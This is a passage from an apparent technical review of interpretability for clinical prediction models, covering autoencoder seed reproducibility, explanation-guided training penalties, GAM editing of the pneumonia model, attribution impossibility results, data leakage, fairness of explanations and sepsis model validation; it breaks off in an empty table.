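Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed. If a different seed produces different units, the units reflect the training run as much as the model being explained. Sainsbury and colleagues found that only 21% of the units in layer 6 recurred across three seeds. Yeo and colleagues report that 77% of matched units shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% of random pairs. The 21% and 77% can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of all units in the layer and the second is a share of only the matched units.

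Sainsbury and colleagues compared the directions of units in a space of 384 activations. They counted a unit as recurring only if the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, exceeded 0.7 for every pair of seeds. Yeo and colleagues compared lists of variables, each with at most three weights above zero. If two units each have equal weights on three variables and share two of those variables, their cosine similarity is 0.67. They would count towards Yeo and colleagues' 77% but would fail Sainsbury and colleagues' threshold.

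The average cosine between Yeo and colleagues' matched variable lists was 0.724, but the number of pairs above 0.7 can't be determined from this average. The penalty for mixing organ systems also makes similar lists more likely across runs, because it limits which variables can appear together. Units with similar lists may still respond differently to the same patients. The correlation between matched units' responses was only 0.41, though it was higher than the 0.09 for random pairs.

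The studies also used different models and patients, and the share of units that recur varies by layer. In FlatASCEND, 42% of units recurred at the input, where most units detect only a few codes. Only 20% recurred in the final layer, so the units that look most like clinical concepts are among the least reproducible.

*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) found a similar problem in six models that read electrocardiograms, which are continuous signals rather than coded records. On MIMIC data, matched units had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29 to 0.38 across seeds. The spaces spanned by the most active units were much more alike, with an overlap of 0.70 to 0.78. Different runs may therefore capture much the same information but divide it into different units.

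Before citing a unit as evidence about a hospital's model, an analyst should train the autoencoder with several random seeds. In each run, a matching unit should respond to similar variables and be active in the same patients, and switching it off should have a similar effect.

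## Training and editing models to agree with clinical knowledge

Suppose an analyst finds that a hospital's model adds 0.8 to the predicted log-odds of death whenever a record contains a lactate result, and the doctors want it to use only the lactate value. The developer can retrain the model with a penalty for relying on whether the test was ordered. If the model is a GAM, the developer can also redraw one of its curves by hand. Both approaches change the predictions, so mistakes in the doctors' instructions affect patients.

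### A penalty on explanations

A training program adjusts a neural network's weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term for explanations to the usual loss:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −y(n, k) log ŷ(n, k) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [ A(n, d) · ∂/∂x(n, d) Σₖ log ŷ(n, k) ]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

They label the three terms "right answers", "right reasons" and "regular".

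The "right answers" term is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions. y(n, k) is 1 if case n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ(n, k) is the predicted probability. A patient with a predicted 10% risk of death adds 0.105 to the loss if she survives and 2.3 if she dies.

The "right reasons" term needs a mask, A, in which an expert enters 1 for each input that should not matter for case n and 0 for the rest. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities change when an input changes slightly. The term adds up the squared derivatives for the inputs marked 1, so training can lower the loss by making the network less sensitive to those inputs.

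The "regular" term keeps all the weights θ small, which is standard practice. Ross and colleagues advise choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms are about equally large, and they set it to 1,000 in most experiments.

In a logistic regression where the "lactate ordered" column has a weight of 0.8 and the predicted risk is p, the sensitivity used in the explanation penalty is 0.8 × (1 − 2p). At a risk of 10%, the sensitivity is 0.64, and its square adds 0.41 to the penalty before multiplication by λ₁. At a risk of 50%, the sensitivity is zero, because a change in the column raises one log probability as much as it lowers the other. In a neural network, the sensitivity can vary from patient to patient, so the order could in principle still influence predictions for patients near 50% without adding to the penalty.

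The researchers considered rewarding high sensitivity to relevant inputs instead. They decided against it because a network should respond weakly even to relevant inputs when a case is clear-cut, and nobody knows in advance how large the sensitivity should be.

One test used tiny artificial images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without a mask, the network always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made it learn the top-row rule instead. Fifty masked images were enough if every training batch included some of them. This was a favourable case for the method because the top-row rule was just as accurate.

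In another test, this time on tabular data, the researchers joined 30 columns of breast tumour measurements to four columns of iris flower measurements, so that the type of flower matched the type of tumour. The network was right 92% of the time, but only 81% when they removed the flower columns from the test data. They report that penalising the flower columns during training avoids this dependence.

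### Masks for pictures and masks for columns

A tumour appears in a different place on every scan, so a radiologist has to mark each image separately. In a table, "lactate ordered" is always in the same column, and a doctor who objects to the model using it usually objects for every patient. The mask then has the same entries in every row, and the developer could delete the column instead. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty because experts' masks may be wrong, and a penalised input can still influence the prediction if the data strongly support using it.

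Masks that differ between patients could still be useful for clinical records. For example, a creatinine value means something different in a patient on dialysis, because the treatment removes creatinine from the blood. A developer could write a rule that masks creatinine for those patients, or one that masks every value filled in by software, without needing a doctor to mark individual records.

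The penalty has two limits with tabular data. It needs gradients, so it does not work with XGBoost. It also measures sensitivity only at recorded values, which in a yes-or-no column are always 0 or 1. A network could respond weakly to small changes around both values and still give very different predictions for 0 and 1. A developer can check for this by shuffling the column after training and seeing whether the predictions change.

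Ross and colleagues also propose a method for cases where no expert has made a mask. It trains a network, masks the inputs to which that network was most sensitive, trains another, and repeats until accuracy falls. An expert then chooses among the networks. This could suit clinical tables, where correlated columns often allow several equally accurate models, such as one that relies on creatinine and another that relies on urea.

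Later image studies have looked at how many masks are needed and how accurate they must be. Rao, Böhle and colleagues used rough boxes around objects instead of exact outlines (*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, 2023). Drawing boxes on 25 photographs, 1% of one training set, raised the share of positive attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points with almost no loss of accuracy.

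They also trained networks on pictures in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. With boxes on 1% of the images, accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 43% to 56%, which is still poor. When the training and test pictures were similar, guidance generally reduced accuracy because the background also helped identify the birds in both sets. A hospital that stops its model from using orders for medical tests can expect a similar loss of accuracy on its own patients, even if the model then works better elsewhere.

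Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, compared masks from a general segmentation program with masks from a network trained alongside the classifier. They blurred everything outside each mask, and all five classifiers were more accurate with the learned masks. The method also penalises differences between neighbouring pixels to keep the masks smooth, which would make no sense for a table.

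### Favouring known risk factors

Experts can also list the columns they trust instead of those they distrust. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Credible Models*, developed this idea for linear models. Among correlated columns, a lasso may keep one with no known connection to the disease. Their penalty, EYE (expert yielded estimates), favours the listed column:

eye(θ) = ‖(1 − r) ⊙ θ‖₁ + √( ‖(1 − r) ⊙ θ‖₁² + ‖r ⊙ θ‖₂² )

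The list r contains 1 for each known risk factor and 0 for every other column. The penalty is U + √(U² + K²), where U is the sum of the absolute weights of the other columns and K² is the sum of the squared weights of the known risk factors.

Suppose creatinine and urea are perfectly correlated and the experts list only creatinine. The predictions depend only on the sum of the two weights, and fitting the model to the data makes that sum 1.

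| Weight of creatinine (listed) | Weight of urea (unlisted) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

The penalty is smallest when all the weight is on creatinine. If the experts list both columns, an equal split gives a penalty of 0.71, compared with 1.00 for using either alone. Wang and colleagues proved that in least-squares regression with perfectly correlated columns, unlisted columns get a weight of exactly zero and listed columns share the weight equally. A simpler penalty, which squares the listed weights and takes the absolute values of the others, lacks this guarantee. Squares grow faster than absolute values, so once the weights are large, using the unlisted column gives a smaller penalty.

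The researchers tested EYE on two sets of patient records. The first covered 143,602 hospital stays, about 1% of which led to infection with *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads in hospitals. It had 4,739 yes-or-no columns, including 264 known risk factors. The second covered 4,000 intensive-care patients, with 130 columns and death in hospital as the outcome. The known risk factors in this set were age and the 15 variables in an established severity score.

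In the table below, average precision is close to 1 if the listed columns have the largest weights.

| Method | Infection: average precision | Infection: AUC | Death: average precision | Death: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.815 |
| EYE with a random list | 0.031 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.792 |
| Lasso | 0.032 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| Weighted lasso | 0.033 | 0.764 | 0.300 | 0.810 |
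| Listed columns only | 1 | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 |

EYE gave the known risk factors much more prominence and lowered AUC only slightly. A model using only those factors predicted infection far worse, so much of the useful information was in other columns. EYE's sixfold gain over the lasso in the infection data is partly due to the lasso's low score, though. A random ordering of the columns would have an average precision of about 0.056, so the lasso ranked the known factors lower than chance would.

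The random list is a more serious problem for the intensive-care result because it scored 0.589, almost as high as the experts' list. The researchers suspect that the columns are so strongly correlated that the model can predict well with either list. If so, a high average precision shows that the model followed the list it was given, but is little evidence that the list was right.

### Learned priors and monotonic curves

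For a table with thousands of columns, experts may not know which ones matter but may know something about each column. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, use such descriptions to guide training. They add this penalty to the ordinary loss:

λ Σₓ ‖Φ(θ, x) − G(M)‖₁

Φ(θ, x) is the list of attributions for patient x, and M is a table that describes the columns. A second network, G, learns to predict each column's importance from its description, and the penalty pulls the attributions towards that prediction. The method assumes that a column has roughly the same importance for every patient. The researchers note that this assumption may not make sense for images, where the object can be anywhere, so the method suits tables better.

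They predicted a marker of Alzheimer's disease from the activity of 12,326 genes in 1,742 samples. The descriptions included whether a gene regulates others. With these descriptions, the mean squared error fell from 0.78 to 0.67, whereas random descriptions gave 0.82. The standard errors were 0.13 to 0.15, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. In a smaller test on leukaemia, the error fell from 0.94 to 0.79.

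For a health record, the descriptions could state whether each column holds a measurement, an order or a billing code. But G learns what is important from the same patients as the main model. If test orders predict death well, G may learn that orders are important and strengthen the pattern the doctors wanted to remove.

A monotonic constraint is simpler. The developer requires that the predicted risk never fall as a chosen column, such as lactate, rises. XGBoost can enforce this by rejecting tree splits that would break the rule. The constraint would be wrong for potassium, which is dangerous at both high and low levels. It also controls the direction of an effect but not its size, so a model that must not lower the predicted risk when doctors order a lactate test could still raise it by 0.8.

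In a GAM, the developer can apply such a constraint after training, and to only part of a curve. Isotonic regression finds the curve closest to the original that never falls, giving more weight to values that many patients have. Suppose three neighbouring ranges of lactate contribute 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the log-odds, with 100, 10 and 90 patients. The second contribution is higher than the third, so isotonic regression replaces both with their weighted average, (10 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.3)/100 = 0.32. The average is close to 0.3 because only ten patients were in the second range.

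### Training for agreement between explanations

Some researchers have responded to disagreement between attribution methods by changing the model instead of the methods. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to predict accurately and to make two attribution methods agree. Their loss combines the prediction error with the correlation between plain gradients and integrated gradients, calculated from both the attribution values and their ranks.

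They tested this on three datasets about bank marketing, house prices and electricity. On the housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between LIME and a smoothed version of gradients rose from 56% to 79%, although the training used neither method. Accuracy on the electricity data fell by less than two percentage points. Stronger training for agreement also made the networks behave more like linear models.

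To check whether the explanations had become meaningless, Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of these columns among its top five in 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and in 9.1% after training for agreement. This is reassuring about columns that contain no information, but it doesn't test how the methods divide importance among correlated columns that are informative. They acknowledge that there are no correct attributions to compare with.

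Agreement between two explanation methods cannot establish that either is faithful to the model, because both can make the same mistake. For example, if a model uses an imputed lactate value to detect that the test is missing, SHAP and integrated gradients will both attribute the prediction to lactate rather than to the missing test. Agreement is even weaker evidence when the model was trained to make the methods agree.

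The same applies to agreement with experts. After training with Ross and colleagues' penalty, a low sensitivity to "lactate ordered" shows only that the penalty worked as intended. To check whether the model still relies on the orders, the developer needs a separate test, such as removing them from the records and running the model again.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known example of a dangerous pattern in a clinical model comes from a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues. A model trained on pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk for those who also had asthma, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Ross and colleagues describe the predicted outcome as readmission to hospital, but later papers that Caruana co-wrote say it was death.

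Patients with asthma probably died less often because they received earlier and more intensive care. The model may have been right about how often they died under the hospital's usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care. If a hospital had used the predictions to send low-risk patients home, patients with asthma could have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

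A test on similar patients would not reveal the problem, because those patients would have received the same care. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) reports AUCs of 0.853 for a GAM, 0.850 for XGBoost and 0.845 for a random forest on the 14,199 patients in this dataset. The GAM's advantage was that anyone could see on a chart how asthma affected its predictions.

The program GAM Changer displays each curve and lets the user reshape it with a few clicks. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) used the program to correct the pneumonia model. A machine learning researcher made each change after discussing it with a physician and two other researchers.

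| Part of the model | Original pattern | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Lower risk of death | Effect removed, so asthma counts as average risk |
| Age 81 to 87 | Sudden rise between 86 and 87 | Straight line from 81 to 87 |
| Age over 100 | Risk similar to that of people 30 years younger | Same risk as people slightly under 100 |

The drop in predicted risk after age 100 might reflect a few unusual patients, or people who live that long may really be more resilient. The physicians wanted strong evidence before accepting a lower risk, since very old patients might otherwise go without care. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program, most of them women, and caused two more false alarms. XGBoost and the random forest had learned the same drop, but it was harder to find in those models.

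The researchers call the asthma edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the predicted risk, and they say further experiments are needed to decide. The program's accuracy display can't show whether it should, because it used patients from the training data. Those patients had received the early care, so a correct edit could easily lower the measured accuracy.

In a second project, a physician edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had learned that risk decreases when blood pressure falls to very low levels. Only 19 of 5,000 children had such readings, most of which were probably errors. The physician raised the predicted risk for these readings anyway, preferring false alarms to missed cases.

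Elsewhere the physician made as small a change as possible. Predicted risk went up and down as breathing rate increased, so the physician used isotonic regression to remove the fluctuations. This kept a plateau that a straight line would have removed. The plateau made clinical sense because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe somewhat fast without having sepsis. Decisions like these depend on the editor's judgement, and one data scientist who tried the program worried that people could add any relationship they wanted.

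### When another column carries the same information

Deleting the asthma column before training may not work as well as editing its effect, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 100 have asthma. Ninety of the patients with asthma and 10 of those without have a prescription for an inhaler. Mortality is 5% with asthma and 11% without, whether or not the patient has an inhaler.

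| | Patients | Expected deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, inhaler | 90 | 4.5 | 5% |
| Asthma, no inhaler | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
| No asthma, inhaler | 10 | 1.1 | 11% |
| No asthma, no inhaler | 890 | 97.9 | 11% |

A model without the asthma column can still separate patients by whether they were prescribed an inhaler. Expected mortality is 5.6% among the 100 patients with an inhaler (5.6 deaths) and 10.9% among the other 900 (98.4 deaths). Removing the column narrows the gap only from 6 percentage points to 5.3, and a doctor inspecting the model for asthma will no longer find it.

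Editing after training works better here. A logistic regression with both columns gives asthma a weight of −0.85 and the inhaler a weight of zero, because the inhaler adds nothing once asthma is known. Setting the asthma weight to zero removes the whole difference. Real models rarely separate correlated columns this cleanly. Boosted trees and many regularization penalties divide an effect among them, so part of it would remain in the inhaler column after the asthma term is removed.

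GAM Changer can help find such a proxy, because it lists the columns in which the patients affected by an edit differ most from everyone else. In the example, 90% of patients with asthma have an inhaler, compared with 10% of all patients. But also removing the effect of inhalers could discard useful information about other lung diseases.

Penalties and constraints during training have the same weakness. If the developer penalises reliance on asthma, or requires that asthma never lower the risk, the program can shift the effect to the inhaler. EYE could even preserve the original pattern, because experts might list asthma as a known risk factor. EYE's formula depends only on the size of a weight, not its sign, so a large negative weight for asthma would count as agreement with the experts.

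A developer can test for a remaining proxy by leaving the asthma diagnoses out of the model, then using them to compare its predictions for patients with and without asthma. In the example, this model predicts an average risk of 6.1% for patients with asthma and 10.9% for the others. Removing the asthma column left most of the difference in place.

### Suppressing concepts in clinical text

A 2026 method applies expert guidance to a model's internal activations instead of its inputs. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, wanted to stop language models from relying on features of hospital notes such as templates and separators. They call the method CAST:

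1. A sparse autoencoder learns 8,192 or more units from a language model's activations on hospital notes.
2. Another language model reads the passages that activate each unit most strongly and labels the unit. It does this three times.
3. The program marks a unit for suppression only if all three labels describe it as an artifact of formatting or de-identification that is unrelated to mortality.
4. During training for the prediction task, the program subtracts the marked units' contributions from the activations and adjusts only the later layers.

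Sainsbury and colleagues used the same subtraction to switch off units in FlatASCEND, but here the later layers learn to predict without those units.

Mu and Chen used 49,832 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. The table shows AUCs for two language models, with the autoencoder at two layers. They also tried deleting the visible artifacts from the notes.

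| Language model and layer | Ordinary training | Artifacts deleted from notes | CAST, standard autoencoder | CAST, nested autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

CAST had a higher AUC than ordinary training in five of eight comparisons. In a separate test on ClinicalBERT, suppressing artifact units improved the predictions, while suppressing the same number of mortality-related units made them worse, so the choice of units matters. The main reason to remove such artifacts is to make the model work better at other hospitals, but the experiments don't show whether it would, because all the notes came from one hospital. Mu and Chen also acknowledge that no clinicians checked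 the labels.

Their experiments don't include coded records. The autoencoder studies by Sainsbury and colleagues and by Yeo and colleagues used coded records or measurements, but neither group retrained the model without the unwanted units, so these studies don't show whether the approach would work on such data.

Deciding which units to suppress would be harder. A row of dashes in a note has no medical meaning, but a lactate order reflects a doctor's concern about a patient. A developer would need clinicians to decide whether each such unit was an artifact. Their decisions might apply to only one autoencoder, because many of FlatASCEND's units did not recur in other training runs.

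## Auditing medical prediction models with explanations

Someone has to find out what is wrong with a model before a developer can retrain or edit it. Attributions helped with this in *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* (Grout, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), a study written mostly by Accenture employees. The researchers trained a recurrent network on American health records to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of high blood pressure within three years. They excluded anyone with an earlier diagnosis and anyone who took blood pressure drugs without a diagnosis.

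Researchers computed SHAP values for 5,000 patients, summed them for each code and showed the highest-ranked codes to a clinician. Some blood pressure drugs had high values. The exclusion rule had missed patients because of alternative spellings, coding errors and missing links between drugs and drug categories. These patients may well have already had high blood pressure without a diagnosis code. After the researchers removed them and retrained the model, its AUC fell from 0.924 to 0.922.

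The faulty version's AUC was 0.002 higher, a difference that would not have made anyone suspicious. The list was useful because a clinician could see that the drugs did not belong there, and the researchers could then check the records. Other entries were harder to judge. For example, a fall risk assessment was among the strongest predictors of a heart attack. Grout and colleagues think the model may have used it as a stand-in for old age and frailty, but the SHAP values can't confirm that.

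An auditor usually wants to know whether a model uses leaked information, serves some groups of patients worse, or will fail at another hospital. High attributions can suggest where to look, but there is a mathematical reason not to treat low attributions as proof that a model has none of these problems.

### Why a low attribution is not an all-clear

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied whether attributions alone show how a model would respond to a small change in one column. They proved that, for several common methods, no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

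The theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Completeness, the property of integrated gradients described earlier, takes this form when the baseline contains many records:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Linearity applies to models that are sums of separate functions, one per column, such as GAMs. It requires each column's attribution to be the same as if that column's function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover conditional Shapley values, which lack linearity when columns are correlated, but they are no safer as a guide because they tend to assign importance to columns the model doesn't use.

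Three invented models show the difficulty. Each uses only lactate, the baseline is 2.0, and the patient's lactate is 4.2.

| How the log-odds depend on lactate | Attribution | Change if lactate rises to 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise by 0.3 per mmol/L | +0.66 | +0.15 |
| Jump by 0.66 at 3.5, otherwise flat | +0.66 | 0 |
| Rise by 1.2 between 2.0 and 3.3, then fall by 0.6 per mmol/L | +0.66 | −0.30 |

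With one column, completeness makes the attribution equal to f(4.2) − f(2.0), which doesn't depend on the model's output above 4.2. An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. In the earlier potassium model, a value of 3.0 had an attribution of zero when the baseline was 5.0, yet a fall to 2.9 would raise the score by 0.21.

Formally, an auditor looking for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, has to distinguish between two hypotheses about a patient x, a column j and a distance δ. The first is that column j is irrelevant near this patient, meaning the output stays the same when the column moves by up to δ and the others keep their values. The second is that the output changes by at least ε.

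Any rule for doing so from the attributions has a specificity and a sensitivity. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right over all models for which the column is irrelevant. Sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right over all models for which the column matters. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both.

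The proof assumes that the column can take any value in an interval around the patient's value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range under test. It also assumes that for any model, the model class contains others that behave the same way near the patient and follow any suitable piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Logistic regression doesn't, and its attributions do reveal how it responds to small changes. The proof doesn't cover boosted trees, because they are step functions, but they have the same problem. For example, if the model in the second row also jumped by 1 at a lactate of 4.5, its attribution would still be 0.66.

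This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. They proved that, for a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

They also trained neural networks on five tables (wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. For 20 test cases from each dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how much the output varied, which gave them a correct answer to compare with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, though not reliably. On the images, every method was close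 to guessing. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tables are often simpler, so the gradient at one point is a better guide to what happens nearby.

None of these tables contained patient records, and the experiments left out yes-or-no columns such as diagnoses. The test also favours methods that measure small changes, since SHAP compares a value with a baseline that may be far away. But users often read SHAP values as the effects of small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

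High attributions are still useful because a column the model doesn't use has an interventional Shapley value of exactly zero. A value larger than the sampling error therefore proves that the model responds to that column for at least some inputs.

### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a direct method: change the value many times and run the model each time. To check one column, the auditor draws n values at random from the range of interest and looks for any change in the output. If the output can't change by more than L times the change in the input, this test has:

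specificity = 1

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a smallest relevant change of 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially if several columns may vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a sensitivity above 90% for ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark. By comparison, KernelSHAP needed 25,400 predictions to explain one patient with eight columns.

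The formula doesn't apply to boosted trees, because their output can jump. An auditor with access to the trees can do better than the formula, though, because the program stores every lactate value at which a tree splits. Running the model once for each interval between neighbouring splits gives every output that changing lactate alone can produce for that patient.

The auditor also has to choose queries that suit the question. Raising creatinine without changing eGFR is acceptable if the auditor only wants to know whether the model uses the creatinine column. To learn what the model predicts for real patients with kidney failure, the auditor has to change the related values too, as in a deletion test. In an event sequence, copying a group of related events from a similar patient may be safer than inserting one event alone.

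### Leaked information

Data leakage occurs when the records used in training or testing contain information about the outcome that doctors won't have when they need the prediction. The end-of-stay orders in the sparse autoencoder study were one example.

Diagnosis codes are another common source of leakage. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* explains that hospitals finalise these codes only after discharge, so a model that uses them to predict an event during the same stay relies on information that would not yet be available. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes subtler leaks that arise when researchers assemble the data. *Label leakage unmasked* covers autism screening, where some models receive as inputs the same questionnaire answers that determine the label. The last column of the table is an estimate of what a doctor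 would notice in a list of attributions.

| Leaked information | How it reveals the outcome | Would it look odd? |
|---|---|---|
| A code for brain death | Staff record it for patients who die in hospital | Yes |
| Patient numbers | Researchers collected cases and controls separately and numbered them in order | Yes |
| Time since admission | Records of sepsis patients end when sepsis begins, while the others cover the whole stay | Probably not |
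| Antibiotics | Doctors have already begun to treat the sepsis that the model should predict | No |
| Questionnaire answers | They add up to the score that defines the label | No |

Attributions are most useful for the first two leaks. Antibiotics and questionnaire answers would look like sensible predictors, so a clinician might take their high attribution rank as a sign that the model is sound. A leak can also be spread over hundreds of rare codes, each with a small total attribution.

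The direct test is to rebuild each record as it stood at the moment of prediction. The auditor needs to know when staff entered each item, which may be much later than the event it describes. Scoring the model on these records shows how well it would have done in practice. This isn't always possible. MIMIC, for example, has no log of changes to its diagnosis codes. Its documentation warns against using them to predict outcomes of the same admission, so researchers should leave them out of such models.

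Another test is to retrain the model without a suspicious group of columns. A large drop in AUC shows that the model depended on them, but removing legitimate information can also lower the AUC. Checking when the entries were made is the only way to tell whether the columns were a leak.

Researchers can also prevent leaks by leaving a gap between the input data and the outcome. *Unveiling the gap in heart failure*, a Brazilian study, removed all events from the 12 months before each patient's first heart failure code, because doctors may record related codes while they are still investigating. The controls need an equivalent cut. Otherwise, a model could identify the patients with heart failure by their lack of recent events.

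Later records can contain the same leak as the training data, so testing a model on a later year doesn't rule out leakage. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) criticised a model for predicting new cases of high blood pressure for leakage, even though its developers had tested it on unseen data from the following year.

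The Accenture study also shows why an auditor should check dates as well as attributions. As printed, its observation window runs to the end of 2018, but its prediction window begins on 1 January 2018. This may be a misprint, because the paper elsewhere gives 1 January 2018 as the cutoff for pretraining. If it isn't, the model's input could include a year of records in which some patients received the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

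### Unequal performance between groups

A model can treat patients differently by race or sex even when those inputs have attributions near zero, because it can often get the same information from other inputs, much as the inhaler prescription stood in for asthma. Grout and colleagues predicted patients' sex from the rest of their records with an accuracy of 98% and an AUC of 0.997, so a network hardly needs a separate entry for sex. They also predicted race better than chance.

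A model that doesn't use sex can still make worse predictions for women. At age 70, a creatinine of 1.2 corresponds to an eGFR of about 65 in a man and 49 in a woman. Only the woman's value is low enough to suggest chronic kidney disease. A model that uses only age and creatinine gives both patients the same risk, and may well underestimate hers. Because the model has no column for sex, the attribution to sex is zero, but adding the column could make the predictions fairer.

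The auditor measures unequal performance by comparing predictions with outcomes in each group. The comparison should include the AUC, the share of cases the alert misses, and calibration (how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies). Suppose an alert flags 75 of 100 men who die and 60 of 100 women who die. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 28. That is good reason to investigate, regardless of how much the explanation attributes to sex, but the auditor needs data on more deaths for a precise estimate.

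Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the fidelity of explanations, or how closely they reproduce a model's predictions. They used data on incomes, law students, criminal defendants and 21,139 intensive-care patients from MIMIC. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a neural network, then explained both with LIME, SHAP, a GAM and a small decision tree. The GAM and the tree were surrogates, simpler models that imitate the original for all cases.

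The largest gap was in the law school data, where LIME's agreement with the neural network it explained was 21 percentage points lower for the worst-served racial group than on average. The gaps between men and women in MIMIC were mostly small. They never exceeded 2.2 points in accuracy, but the largest gap in AUC was 8.1 points, for a decision tree that imitated the logistic regression. The logistic regression's own AUC differed by only 3.6 points between the sexes. The group with the least accurate explanations was not always the minority.

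SHAP had no gap when it used every column. This follows from completeness and doesn't prove that SHAP describes the model's workings equally well for everyone. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer columns, gaps appeared for SHAP and increased for LIME. A hospital display that lists only the top few reasons limits explanations in the same way.

Such gaps matter if an auditor judges a model by studying its surrogate. Let D be the difference between two groups' average predictions. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that:

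D(surrogate) − D(model) = mean error in group 1 − mean error in group 0

The error here is the surrogate's prediction minus the model's. Suppose a model raises an alert for 22% of men and 14% of women, while its surrogate raises one for 20% of each. The mean errors are −2 points for men and +6 for women. The difference between them, −8 points, cancels the model's 8-point gap, so an auditor who looked only at the surrogate would see no difference in alert rates between the sexes.

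Giving more weight to cases that LIME had got wrong reduced the fidelity gaps on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups before fitting the decision tree didn't reduce the gaps consistently, and it made the gap much larger for the logistic regression on MIMIC. Larger gaps led to less equal decisions in a simulation, which is weaker evidence than a study of real decisions.

Developers can also make attributions conceal what a model uses.

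In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of later work, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that observational data cannot show whether explanations are fair without causal assumptions. They also say that equal attributions across groups are necessary but not sufficient for all groups to be able to understand and act on explanations. The claim that equal attributions are not sufficient is convincing, since two groups can receive identical attributions that only one of them can use. But if they mean equal average attributions, it is doubtful that these are necessary in medicine, because pregnancy codes, for example, should contribute to predictions for some patients and not for others.

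### Performance at another hospital

Epic, a large supplier of health record software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression with the same weights at every hospital. In 2021, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published an external validation of the model, done on hospital patients and independently of Epic. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites that study among several that found poor discrimination and calibration. AUCs in external tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

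Wong and colleagues discovered the failure by comparing the model's scores with patients' outcomes. They suggest several causes, including that the model used antibiotics as a predictor and outcome labels that did not reflect clinical criteria. An attribution could have shown that antibiotics raised the score, and an experienced auditor might then have asked whether the alert came too late to help. But the attribution could not have shown how many cases the model missed.

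Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses boosted trees trained on each hospital's own data and a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency encounters in four health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
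|---|---|---|---|---|
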